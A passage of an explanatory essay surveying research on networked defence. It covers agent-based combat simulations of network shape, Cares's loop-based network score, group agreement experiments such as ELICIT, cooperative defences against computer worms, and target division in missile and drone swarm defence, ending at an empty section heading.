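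Dekker tried several shapes of network. The regular one was a double ring in which each agent had four links. He then moved some of its links, which created shortcuts (a small-world network), a random pattern, or a few heavily linked hubs (a scale-free network). He also tried a star. The loss ratio below is the enemy's losses plus one, divided by the networked side's losses plus one. Dekker averaged its logarithm over 2,000 battles for each shape, and the table converts that average back into a ratio:

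| Network | Average number of links between two agents | Node connectivity | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 4.14 | 4.00 | 2.32 |
| Small-world | 3.42 | 2.78 | 2.37 |
| Random | 2.55 | 1.01 | 2.47 |
| Scale-free | 2.44 | 1.00 | 2.52 |
| Star | 1.93 | 1.00 | 2.72 |

Even the worst of these networks, with an average ratio of 2.32, won at least some of its battles, because the ratio could not exceed 60/31, or about 1.9, if all 30 networked agents died. Dekker also reports that the logarithms of the ratios followed an almost perfect bell curve, which implies that the networked agents won at least half of their battles despite being outnumbered two to one. He didn't run the same battle with both sides isolated, but it seems unlikely that 30 isolated agents could have matched this.

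Network shape mattered much less. The best predictor, 1/*D*, explained only 7% of the variance in the results, or 16% with the star included, compared with 95% in the earlier study. *D* is the average number of links between two agents, and the intelligence coefficient in this experiment is proportional to 1/*D*. Messages already travelled quickly relative to the agents. A message took five time units to cross a link, so it needed about 21 units to cross the regular network and 10 to cross the star, while an agent at full speed moves a tenth of a square in 21 units.

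Node connectivity had no effect, and the star network did best, although it should have been the most fragile. Dekker's explanation is that in the 2004 simulation, messages travelled at about the speed of the agents and sensors made mistakes, so enemies could find and destroy a hub. In 2005, the networked side usually killed enemies before they got close enough to see a hub. Dekker had also programmed the hubs to avoid fighting.

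He uses the term "tactical agility" for this combination of near-perfect sensing, fast and reliable communication, and the ability to evade and retaliate. His real-world example is a group of US fighters around an AWACS radar aircraft, which detects almost everything and which the fighters can protect. He doesn't expect the same on land, where buildings and civilians hide enemies and messages pass through many people. A defender who copies the star network without that sensing and protection has a single point of failure.

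### Scoring a network by its loops

Distance is a measure of how quickly information travels, but it ignores what the members do. A network of ten cameras and no guards could have a very short average distance. Jeff Cares's Information Age Combat Model (2005) therefore gives each node, or member of the network, one of four roles, which Deller, Rabadi and colleagues, in *Modeling the Information Age Combat Model*, describe as follows:

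- sensors detect other nodes and report to deciders
- deciders receive reports and direct other nodes
- influencers act on other nodes, for example by shooting at them
- targets have military value but do none of these things

The links have directions. In the simplest useful network, a sensor detects a target and tells a decider, who orders an influencer to act on the target. Cares calls this loop (target → sensor → decider → influencer → target) a combat cycle. If any link is missing, the force can't act on that target.

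To score a network, Cares writes it as a table of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each node. An entry is 1 if the row's node links to the column's node. The score is the table's largest eigenvalue, λ. To find λ, one gives every node a positive value such that λ times a node's value equals the sum of the values of the nodes it links to.

Suppose two control rooms split three cameras and three guards, and there is one burglar, whose value is *t*. In arrangement A, room 1 has two cameras and two guards, and room 2 has one of each.

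- Each guard points only to the burglar, so his value is *t*/λ.
- Room 1 points to two guards, so its value is 2*t*/λ². Room 2 points to one, so its value is *t*/λ².
- Room 1's two cameras are worth 2*t*/λ³ each, and room 2's camera is worth *t*/λ³.
- The burglar points to all three cameras, so λ*t* = (2 + 2 + 1)*t*/λ³.

This gives λ⁴ = 5, so λ is about 1.50. In arrangement B, room 1 has two cameras and one guard, while room 2 has one camera and two guards. The same steps give λ⁴ = 4, so λ is about 1.41.

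Both arrangements have nine nodes and twelve links, but A contains five complete loops and B contains four. In networks of this restricted kind, λ is the fourth root of the number of loops, so ranking them by λ gives the same order as ranking them by number of loops. Cares's full model also allows other links, such as sensors coordinating with each other, and then λ is no longer a simple function of the number of loops.

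### Testing the score, and where it ties

Deller and colleagues built an agent-based simulation to test whether forces with a higher λ win more battles. Each side had seven sensors, three deciders and seven influencers, with each sensor and influencer connected to one decider. Such a force can be arranged in 42 meaningfully different ways. The researchers ran each arrangement against all 42, with 30 random starting positions per pairing, for a total of 52,920 battles.

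The two sides had identical equipment, so any consistent advantage came from the arrangement. The fitted equation for the chance of winning was 1.0162λ − 1.5780, with an R-squared of 0.896. As λ rises from 1.821 to 2.280, the range in the experiment, the chance given by the equation rises from 27% to 74%, which is a large effect for moving a few links.

The score did much worse for a larger force. Deller, Tolk and colleagues (2014), in *Improving C2 Effectiveness Based on Robust Connectivity*, compared three sizes:

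| Sensors, deciders, influencers | Different arrangements | Different values of λ | R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 3, 7 | 42 | 13 | 0.896 |
| 8, 3, 8 | 78 | 24 | 0.876 |
| 9, 5, 9 | 95 | 13 | 0.519 |

In the largest force, 20 arrangements had the same λ of 2.031 because each contained 17 loops. Their performance still differed, which λ can't explain. The arrangement that won most often in the whole experiment didn't have the highest λ either.

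To distinguish between the tied arrangements, Deller and colleagues counted the fewest nodes a force could lose and be left unable to destroy anything. A decider with three sensors and one influencer can be disabled by a single loss, because without the influencer it can't act on what the sensors detect. The number for each decider is therefore the smaller of its sensor count and its influencer count, and these numbers add up to the force's robustness. Robustness is 3 for arrangement A and 2 for B. Among the 20 tied arrangements it ranged from 6 to 9, and the only arrangement with a 9 had the highest win rate, 54%.

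Deller and colleagues conclude that the best indicator combines λ with robustness. Their own equation for the 9-5-9 force suggests something else. It adds about six percentage points to the chance of winning for each point of robustness, while the coefficient of λ is slightly *negative*. Once robustness is in the equation, λ contributes almost nothing. (They say that combining the two raised R-squared from 0.621 to 0.805, although their figure for λ alone was 0.519.)

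The simulation also makes deciders indestructible, which leaves out the danger that made connectivity important in Dekker's earlier work. Deller and colleagues chose this deliberately because deciders would otherwise have been unusually valuable targets, but it favours arrangements that rely on one decider. In the 7-3-7 force, the highest λ comes from giving one decider five sensors and five influencers. That decider accounts for 25 of the 27 loops, so an enemy who destroyed it would leave two. If the deciders instead had three, two and two of each, the force would start with 17 loops and keep at least eight after losing any one decider. This second arrangement might therefore do better against an attacker who can identify the deciders.

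### Metcalfe's law as a measure of combat power

These experiments also bear on the dispute over Metcalfe's law. Dekker's networks all had 30 members, so they all have the same value under the law. Counting links instead would rank the regular network, with 60 links, above the star, with 29, but the star did better. Deller and colleagues' 42 arrangements all had the same number of members and the same number of links, but their chances of winning varied widely.

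These results do not disprove the law as a claim about growth, because no experiment kept the network's shape fixed while adding members to one side. They do mean that the number of members is a poor guide for someone designing a network. Cares's score also implies slower growth than the law does, since λ rises roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, not to its square, even when every node is linked to every other. Deller and colleagues add that full connection would be undesirable even if it were affordable, because members could not process everything they received. Porche and Wilson's infantry simulations for RAND (2006) had found a similar limit for a single link, where adding capacity soon stopped helping.

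### Agreeing on a plan without orders

In the cases so far, a short path has let somebody shoot sooner. It might also help a group agree on a plan. Military writers call it "self-synchronisation" when units align their actions by exchanging information, without detailed orders from above. The F-15 ambush is an example.

Dekker (2013), in *Self-Synchronisation in C2 Networks*, simulated 120 agents that started moving in random directions and gradually adjusted to match the agents they were linked to. Each direction stood for a plan, and he measured how long the whole group took to agree on one. Across 65 networks, the average distance, *D*, was again the best predictor, explaining 77% of the variance in that time. When *D* was at least 3, agreement took roughly 16.4 × *D*^2.23 steps, so halving the distance would cut the time to about a fifth.

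Dekker found an exception in a network of six clusters of 20 agents, with every agent linked to all the others in its cluster and only a few links between clusters. The agents took a median of 1,078 steps to agree. When he removed most of the links inside the clusters, the average distance between agents rose from 2.89 to 4.28, but the time to agree fell to 754 steps. The original network was slower because each tightly linked cluster quickly settled on its own direction, and its members then responded mostly to each other.

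Dekker warns that improving communications inside each part of a coalition could therefore make the whole coalition slower to agree. But the result depends on the model. In another standard model of synchronisation, removing the same links slowed agreement slightly, from 11,490 steps to 13,199. A coalition can also avoid the problem by organising its work so that less agreement is needed. In Dekker's example, a multinational relief force divides a disaster area into zones so that each organisation can work without waiting for the others.

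### The ELICIT experiments

ELICIT is an online game that tests the same ideas on groups. Seventeen players have to work out who will carry out a terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. They receive 68 facts between them, 33 of them relevant, and no two players get the same one. Nobody can solve the puzzle without information from others. In one set of human games, which Dekker re-analysed, the average time to a decision was 26.3 + 5.7*D* minutes, so each extra step between players added nearly six minutes.

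Manso (2012), in *N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT*, replaced the people with software agents and compared five ways of organising them, which come from a NATO model:

- Conflicted: four teams have no contact with each other.
- De-conflicted: the team leaders can also communicate with one go-between.
- Coordinated: the leaders report to a coordinator, who can read every team's website and has to solve the whole puzzle.
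- Collaborative: everyone can communicate with everyone, but leaders and a facilitator give the answers.
- Edge: everyone can communicate with everyone, there are no leaders, and the most common answer counts.

He ran each structure 27 times with different mixtures of fast, average and slow agents. Effectiveness and self-synchronisation run from 0 to 1, and effort-efficiency is effectiveness relative to the work the agents did:

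| | Facts that every agent had | Self-synchronisation | Messages received | Effectiveness | Effort-efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | 0 | 0.42 | 23 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| De-conflicted | 0 | 0.48 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Coordinated | 4 | 0.52 | 32 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Collaborative | 68 | 0.96 | 320 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Edge | 68 | 0.96 | 320 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

More networking produced more sharing and more self-synchronisation, as network-centric theory predicts. But the Coordinated groups were about as effective as the two fully connected ones, with a tenth of the messages and more than twice the effort-efficiency. They had almost no shared awareness, but it was enough that all 68 facts reached the coordinator. The fully connected groups' one advantage was speed. They gave their first complete answer after about 250 time units on average, compared with 292 for the Coordinated groups.

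Full connection also overloaded the slower agents. They were so busy with incoming messages that they never looked anything up themselves, and most Edge groups made up mainly of slow agents did not reach full effectiveness.

The three structures that worked were not all held to the same standard. A Coordinated group succeeded if one agent found the answer, whereas an Edge group needed the most common answer to each part to be right. If every defender has to act on the information, as every guard does when a forged pass is in circulation, a coordinator who finds the answer still has to get it to all of them.

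The result did not hold in 18 earlier games with human players, where the Collaborative groups were the most effective and the most effort-efficient. The Coordinated groups came second on effort-efficiency but fourth on effectiveness, behind the barely connected De-conflicted groups. Each structure was used in only three or four games, so the order could easily change with more. Software does have an obvious advantage in the coordinated structure, because the agents never withheld a fact and the coordinator could always solve the puzzle once it had enough facts. In one of the human games, the coordinator never submitted an answer.

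Manso says the Coordinated structure suits only problems where one person can collect and process all the information in the time available. The ELICIT puzzle easily meets that condition, because the facts don't change and the terrorists take no action while the players work on it.

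## Warnings that spread faster than the attack

An attack that spreads from victim to victim gives defenders less time than the ELICIT players had, but it makes warnings more useful because each one can protect someone the attack hasn't reached.

The best-studied case is the computer worm, a program that copies itself between machines on a network without anyone needing to open a file. *Taxonomy and Effectiveness of Worm Defense Strategies* (Brumley, Liu and colleagues, 2005) reports that the Code Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours and that Slammer infected about 100,000 in ten minutes. Those speeds led several research groups to ask whether automatic warnings could spread faster than a worm.

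### A simple model of the race

Suppose every member of a network is exposed, infected or protected. Call the three shares *s*, *i* and *p*, so that *s* + *i* + *p* = 1. Exposed members leave their group in two ways:

- they become infected, so *i* grows at the rate β*is*
- they become protected, so *p* grows at the rate (μ + γ*p*)*s*

Here β is the number of members that one infected member would infect per hour if everyone else were exposed. Exposed members discover the attack and protect themselves without help at the rate μ. The rate γ is the number of members that one protected member would warn per hour if everyone else were exposed, and in this model a warning protects whoever receives it. Isolated defenders have γ = 0.

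Dividing the first rate by the second cancels *s* and removes time from the problem:

d*i*/d*p* = β*i* / (μ + γ*p*)

If a share *i*₀ is infected at the start and nobody is protected, the solution is

*i* = *i*₀(1 + γ*p*/μ)^(β/γ)

For isolated defenders this becomes *i* = *i*₀e^(β*p*/μ). The race ends when nobody is still exposed, so that *i* + *p* = 1. Together, the two equations give both shares.

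The table illustrates the model with invented rates. One member in a thousand is infected at the start, and β is ten times μ.

| Speed of warnings | Final share infected |
|---|---|
| No warnings (γ = 0) | 40% |
| A tenth of the attack's speed (γ = μ) | 26% |
| Half the attack's speed | 3.4% |
| Same speed as the attack | 1.1% |
| Twice the attack's speed | 0.5% |

The slowest warnings help little because they can at most double the rate at which exposed members become protected, and they approach that limit only near the end. Doubling μ instead, the rate at which isolated defenders discover the attack, would leave only 9% infected. Faster warnings help much more because each newly protected member warns others, who warn others in turn.

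Warnings at half the attack's speed work so well because many members discover the attack independently, which gives the warnings many starting points. If μ were a hundred times smaller, warnings as fast as the attack would leave 50% infected instead of 1.1%.

Delay also lets the attack infect more members. If each infected member infects one other per hour at first, the infected share grows from 0.1% to 1% in about 2.3 hours. If nobody notices the attack until then, warnings that spread at half its speed would leave 23% infected instead of 3.4%.

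In this highly simplified model, everyone can reach everyone else, warnings are always true and take effect immediately, and infected members never recover. Members also discover the attack at the same rate however widespread it is, and the attacker never adapts.

The formula for the isolated case (γ = 0) matches a published result while the infected share is small. In *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005) studied machines that download patches, or software repairs, from servers. They found that the number of machines eventually infected grows roughly exponentially with the ratio of the infection rate to the patch rate.

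### The friends protocol

Real organisations accept warnings only from selected sources. *Cooperative Response Strategies for Large Scale Attack Mitigation* (Nojiri, Rowe and Levitt, 2003) describes a "friends protocol" in which each organisation shares warnings with a limited number of others, such as close business partners. A device at the edge of each organisation's network monitors incoming and outgoing traffic. Each alert from a friend raises the device's alert level. When the level passes a threshold, the device blocks traffic that looks like the worm and alerts its own friends. It stops blocking after it has detected no worm activity for a while.

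Protection builds up quickly because the devices block traffic in both directions. An infection attempt between two organisations has to get past both of their devices, so if half of all devices are blocking, only a quarter of these attempts get through.

Nojiri and colleagues simulated a worm spreading among 729 organisations, each with eight vulnerable machines. A device started blocking after three alerts from friends. The worm infected fewer than 20% of the machines when organisations had an average of 16 friends, compared with nearly 50% when they had 8. The study compared only 8, 12 and 16 friends, so it doesn't show how organisations with no friends would have fared.

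When Nojiri and colleagues replaced random lists of friends with lists designed to keep the paths between organisations short, devices reacted sooner and the worm infected fewer machines. This agrees with Dekker's finding that average distance is a good predictor of how fast a network responds.

The worm stopped spreading after 15 time steps, but organisations went on blocking for nearly 90 steps, possibly stopping legitimate traffic as well. False alarms also spread further when organisations had more friends. But an organisation that stops blocking early is exposed to a slow worm. In one simulation, devices stopped blocking because they rarely detected the worm, although the machines behind them were still vulnerable.

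Defenders' warnings can travel only along links that organisations have agreed on in advance, while a worm can jump to any machine. In an undated note, *Analysis of the Worm Detection problem*, Aspnes, Saia and colleagues prove that warnings can still outpace the worm. In their model, a fixed share of machines, placed at random, are detectors that the worm can't infect. No detector responds until the worm has infected ln *n* machines in a network of *n*, or about 14 in a million.

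The proof requires roughly that the number of infected machines grows by a factor of less than two each round, while the number of alerted machines grows by a factor at least twice as large as the worm's. The agreed links must also be spread widely enough that any group of machines has many neighbours outside it. Under these conditions, the infected share almost certainly shrinks towards zero as the network gets larger. The result is reassuring about friend lists, but it assumes that warnings spread much faster than the worm.

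### When only some members take part

*Analyzing Cooperative Containment of Fast Scanning Worms* (Kannan, Subramanian and colleagues, 2005) compares networked defenders with isolated ones. The defenders are firewalls, each of which controls the traffic between one local network and the internet. A firewall examines outgoing traffic for signs that its own network is infected. By the time it finds them, it is too late to save that network, but the firewall can still keep it from infecting others.

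Their measure is the fraction of vulnerable networks that escape infection. If firewalls don't warn each other, this depends on how many other networks an infected network infects before its firewall notices:

scans per second × chance that a scan succeeds × average seconds until detection

When the product is below 1, the outbreak dies out and no warning is needed. At 1.5, about 40% of networks escape, and at 2, about 20% do. The standard worm, which scans as fast as Slammer and has twice as many potential victims as the widespread Blaster worm, gives 20,000 × 0.0005 × 0.2 = 2. Detecting it twice as fast would halve the product to 1, where isolated firewalls could almost stop the worm.

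With warnings, more than 95% of networks escaped infection even when only 10% of firewalls took part. In the simplest version, a firewall that detects an infection marks suspicious outgoing packets, so each packet the worm sends also warns the firewall at its destination. A faster worm therefore spreads warnings faster, and the share of networks that escapes falls only slowly as the scanning rate rises. A worm written to stop scanning once the local firewall detected it would require firewalls to send separate warning messages.

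The 95% figure counts only the networks whose firewalls take part. The others have no protection and can go on infecting each other, which Kannan and colleagues say the scheme can't prevent. If 10% of networks took part, 95% of those escaped infection and all non-members were infected, only 9.5% of all networks would escape. The scheme protects its members very well, but at that level of participation it would hardly limit the worm's overall reach.

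In another case, an attacker began with 50,000 infected machines, each in a different one of the 100,000 networks. Warnings could still save the other 50,000 networks, and about 97% of those escaped. The overall escape rate was only 48.63% because it includes the networks infected at the start.

Brumley and colleagues measured infection separately for members and non-members. In their model, members receive a perfect filter at a fixed reaction time after the outbreak begins. Before then, everyone is equally exposed, and afterwards the worm can't infect any more members. The share of members infected therefore depends on the reaction time, not on the number of members. Non-members benefit a little because some of the worm's attempts hit protected machines.

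The simulations used a reaction time of two hours for Code Red and one minute for Slammer. At the simulated contact rates, Code Red would multiply about 37-fold in two hours and Slammer about 265-fold in a minute. If either worm started from a few machines, most of the internet would still be uninfected after that time. Whether 25% or 75% of vulnerable machines took part, almost all members escaped Code Red, while all non-members became infected.

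However, the model assumes that small and large groups react equally fast. In practice a larger group would probably notice a worm sooner, because it has more places where the worm could appear. The conclusion that members don't benefit from a larger group therefore follows partly from the assumption of equal reaction times.

### Slowing the attack down

Defenders can also help warnings spread faster than a worm by slowing the worm down. Rate limiting caps the number of different outside addresses a machine can contact per second. Most machines contact few new addresses in normal use, but many worms have to try thousands to find a victim.

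Rate limiting alone works well only if nearly everyone takes part, because it slows infected machines rather than protecting healthy ones. Brumley and colleagues calculate that even perfect limits on half of all machines would only halve a worm's speed, while limits on 90% would cut it to a tenth. Participants gain little by joining because they are as likely to become infected as non-participants.

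Researchers at SRI International, a Californian research institute, and the University of California, Davis, combined rate limiting with warnings. In *A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues (2004) simulated 100 networks of ten machines each. They used worm speeds of 10, 100 and 1,000 scans per time step, and a limit of ten outside addresses per step.

Against the fastest worm, the friends protocol with groups of 25 took effect only after 80% of the machines were infected. Rate limits alone delayed the worm but didn't stop it. When the protocol and rate limits were combined, the worm never infected a significant share of the machines, because the limits slowed it enough for the warnings to spread faster.

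The two defences can also interfere with each other. Against the medium-speed worm, the friends protocol did better without rate limits. Porras and colleagues explain that gateways send alerts when they detect infection attempts, and rate limits left fewer attempts to detect. The difference was small, though, and each setting had only ten runs.

Larger groups of friends didn't always help either. Without rate limits, only the smallest groups had much success against the fastest random-scanning worm. This was probably because Porras and colleagues set the alert threshold in proportion to group size, so members of a large group needed more alerts before they could act. With rate limits, larger groups did better at every worm speed.

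They also tested a worm that made 90% of its attempts inside the network it had already infected. Rate limits at the edge of the network hardly affected it, but warnings between networks still helped against the fast and medium-speed versions.

In a later study, Briesemeister and Porras (2005), in *Microscopic Simulation of a Group Defense Strategy*, used the rate limit as the detector. When a machine tried to contact more than ten addresses in a second, the router for its network warned nine others. A router that received enough warnings close together began to block the worm. The table gives the average share of machines infected after 200 simulated seconds, over 100 runs per setting:

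| Alerts needed before blocking | Slow worm (10 scans/s) | Medium worm (100 scans/s) | Fast worm (1,000 scans/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 13% | 29% |
| 3 | 67% | 14% | 32% |
| 4 | 74% | 16% | 35% |
| 5 | 80% | 17% | 40% |

The slow worm did by far the most damage. It scanned at exactly the permitted rate and set off the detector only when delays in the network bunched its packets together. By the time a router started blocking, at least one machine behind it was already infected. Briesemeister and Porras conclude that the slow worm would eventually infect every machine, so the 65% to 80% in the table is only the share infected when the simulation ended.

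In the 2004 simulations, large groups using the friends protocol contained a worm that scanned at the same slow rate, but the gateways in those simulations detected every infection attempt. Warnings can easily overtake a slow attack only if a defender recognises it. An attacker who knows what triggers the detectors can try to stay below their threshold.

### What the warning contains

A warning is more useful if the recipient can act on it. Brumley and colleagues compare filters, which recognise the worm's traffic, with blacklists, which name the machines it has infected. A filter is made once and works against every copy of the worm, while a blacklist needs a new entry for every infected machine. To stop the worm with a blacklist, defenders have to add each machine before it infects another, which for Slammer means within about ten seconds.

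In a simulation of the Code Red worm, a blacklist that took 20 minutes to add each infected machine left about 40% of participating machines infected. A filter that blocked copies of the worm left almost none infected, even though it took two hours to arrive. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because the model assumes it blocks every copy of the worm and nothing else.

Briesemeister and Porras suggest a filter that blocks packets matching the destination port and size of those the rate limiter has caught. That would work against a worm like Slammer, which sent very similar packets to one port, but making a filter would be much harder for a worm that varied its packets. Their simulation assumes that the filter works.

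Aspnes and colleagues describe a more ambitious solution called Vigilante, whose alerts contain a proof that a security flaw exists. The recipient's computer checks the proof, so it doesn't have to trust the sender, and makes its own filter. For the Slammer worm, generating the alert took 18 milliseconds, checking it took 10 and making the filter took 24. In simulations, one detector per thousand machines was enough to keep infections below 5%. Changing the worm's code doesn't make the alert useless, because the proof concerns the flaw. But Vigilante can't help against an attack that doesn't exploit a flaw a computer can check, such as the forged pass at warehouse 1.

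The most complete remedy is a patch that protects exposed machines and cures infected ones. Shakkottai and Srikant (2006), in *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms*, compared distributing such a patch from a fixed set of servers with letting machines download it from any machine that already had it. In the second case, every patched machine becomes a new source, so the patch spreads the way the worm does.

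They modelled a worm like Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable machines:

| How the patch spreads | Peak number infected | Time until the worm is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed servers | 230,000 | 25 hours |
| Between machines, at the worm's speed | 110,000 | 14 hours |
| Between machines, at twice the worm's speed | 1,800 | 5 hours |

When the patch spreads between machines faster than the worm, the peak number of infected machines grows only as *N*^(1/*r*), where *N* is the total number of machines and *r* is the patch's speed divided by the worm's. At *r* = 2, the peak grows with the square root of *N*. At *r* = 1 or below, it grows in proportion to *N*, as it does with fixed servers. Halving the worm's speed doubles *r*, so rate limiting can help far more when machines also share patches.

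Shakkottai and Srikant checked the fixed-server curve against measurements of Code Red and found a reasonable match, but they had no data for sharing between machines because nobody had built such a system. They also give two inconsistent rates for real patching during the outbreak. Their model uses about 7,800 machines patched every 33 minutes, but they report 15,000 patched in eight hours, about a seventh of that rate. If the lower figure is right, fixed servers would do even worse than the table suggests.

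In Shakkottai and Srikant's simulation, a patch that spread as fast as the worm still allowed 31% of machines to be infected at the same time. In the worked example above, equally fast warnings left only 1.1% infected, even though they cured nobody. The main reason for the difference is that members in the example could also discover the attack themselves, so protection started in many places at once. In the simulation, the patch started on ten machines and the worm on 25, and other machines could get the patch only from one that already had it.

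## Dividing attackers among defenders in swarm and missile defence

A missile or interceptor drone stops one attacker at most, so defenders can't copy their protection to one another the way networked computers can copy a worm filter. If two defenders fire at the same attacker when one shot would have been enough, they have one shot fewer for the rest. This can happen even when every defender sees the whole attack.

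### Counting the leakers

Suppose *N* attackers arrive together and the defenders fire *M* shots at the same moment. Each shot targets one attacker and destroys it with probability *q*.

If the defenders choose targets at random, a given shot has a 1/*N* chance of going at a given attacker, and so a *q*/*N* chance of destroying it. The attacker survives all *M* shots with probability (1 − *q*/*N*)^*M*. Summing over the *N* attackers gives the expected number of leakers:

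*N*(1 − *q*/*N*)^*M*

If the defenders divide their shots evenly, each attacker faces *M*/*N* shots and the expected number is

*N*(1 − *q*)^(*M*/*N*)

With ten attackers and shots that succeed 80% of the time, the two formulas give these results:

| | Leakers, random choice | Leakers, even division | Chance of no leakers, random choice | Chance of no leakers, even division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
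| 10 shots | 4.3 | 2.0 | under 0.01% | 11% |
| 20 shots | 1.9 | 0.4 | 8% | 66% |

Ten shots divided well among the attackers do about as well as twenty fired at random. The advantage of dividing them well is even larger if letting a single attacker through counts as failure, as it might for a ship that one missile can sink.

Dividing attackers among defenders matters less when the weapons are poor. If each shot succeeds only 30% of the time, ten shots at randomly chosen attackers leave 7.4 leakers on average, and ten divided shots leave 7.0. Most first shots miss, so a second shot at the same attacker is usually still needed.

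The second formula is exact only when the shots divide evenly among the attackers. For five shots at ten attackers it gives 4.5 leakers, which is impossible because five shots can stop at most five attackers. When there are fewer shots than attackers, the correct number is *N* − *qM*, or 6 here. Both formulas also assume that shots succeed or fail independently. If one attacker is hard for every weapon to hit, extra shots at it help less than the formulas predict.

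### Saturation

Attackers can respond to good coordination by sending more than the defenders have shots for, which military analysts call saturation. The next table keeps the defenders at ten shots with an 80% success rate and varies the number of attackers:

| Attackers | Leakers, random choice | Leakers, best division | Leakers prevented by dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
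| 20 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 32.7 | 32.0 | 0.7 |

Dividing attackers among defenders helps most when there are as many shots as attackers. As attackers increasingly outnumber shots, defenders who choose at random seldom pick the same target, so there is little duplication to remove. Most of the attackers that get through do so because nobody had a shot for them. When *N* attackers greatly outnumber *M* shots, each with probability *q* of destroying its target, dividing the attackers stops roughly *M*(*M* − 1)*q*²/(2*N*) more of them than choosing at random, so doubling the number of attackers halves the benefit.

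The calculation treats all attackers as equally dangerous. If some are heading for a hospital and others for an empty field, coordinated defenders could still agree to stop those heading for the hospital, and that might matter much more than the 0.7 in the last row.

The result also depends on how much time the defenders have. If they could fire one shot, see whether it worked and tell everyone before the next shot, they would never fire at an attacker they had already destroyed. Twenty shots at ten attackers would then leave fewer than 0.001 leakers on average, instead of 0.4. Attackers who arrive together give the defenders less time to do this.

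### Why concentration matters

Unlike the leaker formulas, two older models account for defenders lost during the fight, and both show what happens when attackers concentrate on part of a divided defence.

The first is the square law of Frederick Lanchester, who applied it to air combat during the First World War. Munoz (2011), in *Agent-Based Simulation and Analysis of a Defensive UAV Swarm*, gives its equations. If *B* defenders fight *R* attackers, each defender destroys attackers at the rate α and each attacker destroys defenders at the rate β:

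d*B*/d*t* = −β*R* and d*R*/d*t* = −α*B*

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leads to

α(*B*₀² − *B*²) = β(*R*₀² − *R*²)

where *B*₀ and *R*₀ are the starting numbers. A side's strength therefore depends on the square of its numbers. Ten attackers and ten equally good defenders would wipe each other out. But if the defenders are at two sites, five at each, and the attackers take one site at a time, √(100 − 25) = 8.7 attackers survive the first fight and √(75 − 25) = 7.1 survive the second. The attackers lose about three of their number and destroy all ten defenders.

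The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy and switches to a live one as soon as its target is destroyed. It therefore takes for granted the division of targets that real defenders have to arrange. Lanchester's linear law covers unaimed fire, where each side's losses depend on the product of the two sides' numbers. Under that law, the ten attackers would lose five at each site and finish with none, so splitting the defenders would not weaken them.

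The second model comes from Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer and tactician. Missiles do their damage in bursts, so his salvo equations count one burst at a time. In their basic form, the number of ships a fleet loses is

(missiles fired at the fleet − missiles its ships can stop) / hits needed to disable a ship

Suppose four ships can each stop five missiles, and two hits disable a ship. If seven missiles target one ship and it defends itself alone, it stops five and the other two disable it. If all four ships can fire at any missile, they can stop up to twenty, so they stop all seven. But if the attackers send seven missiles at each ship, 28 in all, they disable the whole fleet whether or not the ships share their defences, because each ship needs all its shots to defend itself. The equation also assumes coordination, because it adds up the ships' defences as if no two ships ever fired at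 the same missile.

### Dividing targets without a commander

The simplest rule is for each defender to go after the nearest attacker. This needs no messages, but defenders close together tend to pick the same attacker.

Defenders can also agree on zones beforehand, which works well if the attackers spread out evenly but badly if they concentrate. Suppose ten defenders cover two zones, with five shots per zone. If five attackers enter each zone, the expected number of leakers is 2.0, the same as with perfect coordination. If all ten attackers enter one zone, only five shots can reach them and an average of six leak through. Had all ten defenders been able to fire at those attackers, choosing targets at random, the average would have been 4.3.

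In a third method, every defender runs the same calculation on the same list of positions. Algorithms can find the pairing of defenders and attackers with the shortest total distance, and each defender then takes the attacker it is paired with. This works only if the lists match, because two defenders with slightly different lists may each conclude that the other is taking the attacker between them.

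Such differences cause fewer problems in an auction. Suppose drone 1 is 100 metres from intruder X and 200 metres from intruder Y, while drone 2 is 150 metres from X and 600 metres from Y. Under the nearest-target rule, both drones chase X. In an auction where the shortest distance wins, drone 1 takes X and drone 2 is left with Y, so both intruders are covered, but the drones travel 700 metres in total. The best pairing, with drone 1 taking Y and drone 2 taking X, would total 350 metres.

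Defenders can auction targets among themselves without a central auctioneer. Each defender keeps a table of the best bid it has heard for each target and who made it, and passes the table to its neighbours. A defender that learns of a better bid than its own gives up that target and bids for another. The defenders only have to agree on who won each target, so this can work even if they have different information about the attack.

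Agreement takes time, though, because news of a better bid travels one link per exchange. Dekker found that average distance affects how fast a group agrees on a plan, and this probably applies here. A fast attack may arrive before a group whose members are many links apart has finished bidding.

Losing part of the network can also remove most of the benefit of coordination. Suppose ten defenders face ten attackers, again with an 80% success rate, and the link between two groups of five fails. Every defender can still talk to the four others in its group, so each group picks five different targets, but it doesn't know which five the other group has picked. The expected number of leakers is 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8)² = 3.6, compared with 2.0 for the whole network and 4.3 for no coordination, so about two-thirds of the benefit is lost.

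Another problem arises when a defender claims a target and is then destroyed. If the others keep respecting its claim, nobody stops that attacker. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) studies a similar problem for drones that take up places in a formation. Each drone broadcasts one message per time step to those within radio range and gets no notice when another drone is destroyed. The study also compares the total distance the drones must cover after claiming their places with the shortest possible total. By that kind of measure, the auction above would score 700/350, or 2. Attackers, unlike places in a formation, can shoot back or try to get past, so defenders would have to settle their claims faster than these drones do.

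Some groups can do useful work without exchanging messages. *Decentralized UAV Swarms for Ground Target Protection in GPS- and Communication-Denied Environments* (2026) reports a successful test of drones that encircle a moving ground vehicle to protect it from other drones. Without communication or global positions, they adjust the ring's size and rotation to the vehicle's estimated speed. A ring divides up directions as zones divide up an area, and it probably has the same weakness, because attackers who all come from one side meet only the drones on that side.

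### A simulation with equal forces

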